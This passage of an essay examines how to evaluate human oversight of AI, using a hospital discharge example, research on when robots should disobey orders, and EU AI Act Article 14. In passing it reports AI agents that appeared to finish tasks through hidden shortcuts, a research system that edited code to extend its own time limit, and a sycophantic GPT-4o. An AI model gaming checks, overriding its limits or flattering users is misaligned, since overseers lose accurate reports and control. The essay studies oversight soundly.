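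Δ = expected reward from the robot's choice − expected reward from the person's order

If the robot has the right features and makes the best possible inference, Δ is never negative. The robot can do better than a fallible person by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it gains more from disobeying people who make more mistakes. So far, this supports Walter's proposal to limit oversight that does not help.

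The result can change when the robot's model leaves out some of the features that matter to the person. In simulations, such robots obeyed less often than they should have, and Δ could fall below zero, meaning their owners would have been better off with a robot that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage. It made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but the robot still eventually gained as much as it could from its own judgement.

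A small example shows why a missing feature leads to disobedience. Suppose a robot choosing between discharge, observation and admission knows only their costs, which are 0, 1 and 2. It will choose discharge if it thinks the doctor wants to save money, and admission if it thinks she wants to spend it. Observation is never the single best option, whatever weight the robot puts on cost, so it will never follow an order to observe a patient, however often she repeats it.

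We can now add a feature for a safe place to recover. Observation and admission each get a value of 1, because one night is long enough for a social worker to find the patient somewhere to stay, and discharge gets 0. If safety is worth 2 and each unit of cost subtracts 1, then discharge scores 0, observation scores 1 and admission scores 0. Observation now scores highest, so the order to observe makes sense and the robot can obey it.

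Milli and colleagues turn this into a way of detecting missing features. It relies on a robot that chooses whichever weights make the person's orders most probable. After a single order, such a robot can nearly always find weights that make the order the best choice, so it should nearly always obey. If it often cannot, its features are probably incomplete. The method works like this:

1. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted for ten orders in the simulations.
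2. For each of those orders, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it ever received.
3. If the answer is almost always yes, it starts to act on its own estimate. If not, it goes on obeying.

In simulations with missing features, robots that used this check performed better than robots that did not. When no features were missing, the check did not reduce performance.

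The same paper suggests that knowing exactly how error-prone the person is matters less. Milli and colleagues' β is the reciprocal of the one in the robot-arm studies, so zero means a perfectly rational person and higher values mean more random orders. Their usual setting of 2 is 0.5 on the robot-arm scale, at which a person is about 1.6 times as likely to order one action as another worth one unit less reward. If a robot chooses the most probable weights, a wrong value of β does not change how it acts, because the error multiplies all the weights by the same number and leaves the best action unchanged, but rescaling the weights cannot make up for a missing feature.

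This result is encouraging for an organisation that wants to settle its metric before measuring its overseers, but it holds only for random errors. It also does not hold for the robot that Milli and colleagues call optimal, which combines orders with prior beliefs about what people want.

The check for missing features also has gaps. A doctor who orders admission for every patient would pass it, because the robot could conclude that she likes spending money. A doctor with a false belief about a symptom might fail it, and the robot would then keep following her mistaken orders. Obedience is therefore sensible while someone investigates, but a poor permanent rule. Milli and colleagues similarly want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to follow orders, but to err towards obedience until their models of people are better.

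### Losing the evidence

If the hospital took away the doctors' power to override, its original score would rise from 870 to 900. The widened score would fall from 915 to 855, but nobody would be calculating it. The hospital would also lose the 60 disputed cases for every 1,000 patients the system assessed, which were its best clue that housing mattered. A hospital can still limit the doctors' role after widening the metric, but if it limits their role first, it may never learn that this was a mistake.

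Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe the sort of evidence that would be lost. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine research tasks. Some agents appeared to have completed a task until closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut, misaligned the data or relied on a flawed reference. Passi and Singh also recount a test by the company Sakana AI of a system for automating research. When its experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, which a metric that counted finished experiments would have rewarded.

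An organisation that wants to cut the cost of oversight can keep some of the evidence by having people review a random sample. If the doctors reviewed one patient in ten, they would find four or five of the 45 unsafe discharges in every 1,000 cases. They would need about 10,000 patients to collect as many examples as full review found in 1,000, and patients outside the sample would be unprotected in the meantime. The hospital could instead ask doctors to review every case and record any objections without acting on them. That would preserve more evidence but would not prevent any of the harm.

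Restoring oversight later may also be difficult. Gaube and colleagues warn that working with AI can wear away the expertise needed to oversee it, because people get less practice and feedback. Doctors who have spent several years accepting the system's decisions may no longer notice what they once objected to.

### When oversight has to change first

Some harms are too urgent to wait for a new metric. Walter mentions the first known US case of a man wrongfully arrested because facial recognition software misidentified him. This is clearly a failure even without a wider metric, so if officers are approving false matches, their department should tighten its checks at once. The AI Act takes this approach to some biometric systems, generally forbidding anyone to act on an identification until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it.

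An immediate change is easiest to justify when the harm would count under both the existing metric and any plausible replacement. When people disagree about whether something is a harm, it is safer to add a reviewer or pause the system than to remove overrides, because the organisation will still hear the objections. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o before it had a test for sycophancy, and it did not have to silence any testers to do so. Extra checks can also do harm, so any interim rule should have an end date. For example, requiring two doctors to approve every discharge would probably fill more beds with people who do not need them.

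Oversight can also be too weak to reveal what is wrong with the metric. The EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used to set grades in 2020. The algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used it. In such a case, someone needs the authority to act on objections before the organisation can learn much from overrides.

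Overseers need more than authority. Passi and Singh argue that overseers of AI agents need to understand the system, see what it is doing, control it and step in before an error becomes serious. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. If overseers lack any of these, a poor result on Walter's test may reflect their working conditions more than their judgement, and improving those conditions does not have to wait for a new metric.

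### Guarding against convenient criteria

Revising the metric first also has a risk, because people can widen it to excuse whatever the overseers did. In the hospital example, a criterion that counted all 60 disputed admissions as justified would give oversight a benefit of 30 − 60 + 60 + 60 = 90. Someone who chooses the criterion after seeing the overrides can always find one that does this, if only by listing the features of those 60 patients.

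Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe a similar problem in audits in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* They argue that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, and an organisation could defend whatever it did in hindsight as the best possible option.

A revised metric can make oversight look better than it is without any dishonesty. Suppose the doctors had no good reason for the 60 admissions, and an analyst searches 100 possible criteria for one that would justify them. Each criterion fits a fifth of patients and is unrelated to the doctors' decisions. A typical criterion will fit about 12 of the 60 patients, but the best of the 100 will fit about 20 by luck. If the 30 corrections are unaffected, oversight will appear to have a benefit of 30 − 60 + 20 + 20 = 10. In the next 1,000 cases, the same criterion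 will fit only about 12 of the disputed patients, and the benefit will fall to −6.

The hospital should therefore test a criterion on cases it did not use to find that criterion, as it would when choosing an automated check, and decide beforehand how the criterion will count. It should also check how common the problem is among patients whom the doctors were content to discharge. In the earlier example, 45 of the 60 disputed patients (75%) had nowhere safe to go, compared with 84 of the 840 whose correct decisions nobody disputed (10%). A gap of that size in fresh cases would be good evidence that the doctors overrode decisions because of housing or something closely related to it. If the two rates were similar, the hospital might still decide that housing matters, but it could not use housing to explain the overrides.

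Every version of the metric needs a date, a written reason and a list of the cases that prompted it. The hospital should keep the old versions. When it publishes scores under both the old and new rules, it should give each score with and without oversight. A reader who sees only the widened scores of 855 and 915 would not know that the benefit of oversight depends entirely on the new criterion. Someone who doubts the criterion can use all four figures to reach a different conclusion.

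Who approves the change also matters. Overseers benefit from a metric that shows they were right, and a manager who wants to save on their salaries benefits from one that does not. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many cases and redesign the system. Doctors could report a recurring problem to colleagues responsible for systemic oversight, who would test the proposed criterion without judging their own overrides.

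Finally, the hospital should decide in advance what would persuade it to limit oversight. Otherwise its doctors could respond to each bad result by proposing another criterion, and Walter's test would never take place. The hospital might allow six months to investigate the objection, run the comparison on new cases under the revised metric, and restrict overrides if they still do more harm than good. A later objection could reopen the question, but it would have to meet the same conditions for widening the metric as the first.

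### What the AI Act leaves open

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on automated output. This requirement partly answers Walter's complaint that the proposal took human reliability for granted. But Article 14 does not include his comparison of outcomes with and without intervention, or his mechanism for limiting oversight that fails.

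The aim of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the article does not provide a metric for this. A developer could show that its overseers improve a system's accuracy without showing that they protect anyone's rights, and overseers who lower the accuracy score might still be protecting those rights.

Langer and colleagues describe two ways of testing whether an organisation complies. An auditor could use a checklist, asking whether overseers have had training and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an organisation could pass and still have overseers who miss serious errors. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure how often they detect problems and override the right outputs. This gives better evidence but is expensive, and the results may not apply to other workplaces. Langer and colleagues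 suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer.

An experiment still needs a way to tell which outputs the overseers should have overridden. Langer and colleagues point out that this can be hard to establish for fundamental rights. Fairness, for instance, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. Overseers could therefore pass a test based on one definition but fail a test based on another. In 2026, Gaube and colleagues still listed how to evaluate oversight as an open question in the field.

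There is some time to work on the answer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) reset the dates for the part of the EU AI Act that contains Article 14, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

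Organisations can use this period to record each override and the reason for it while their overseers still have the power to override. If they wait until the rules apply, they may have to test their oversight against whatever their systems already measure.
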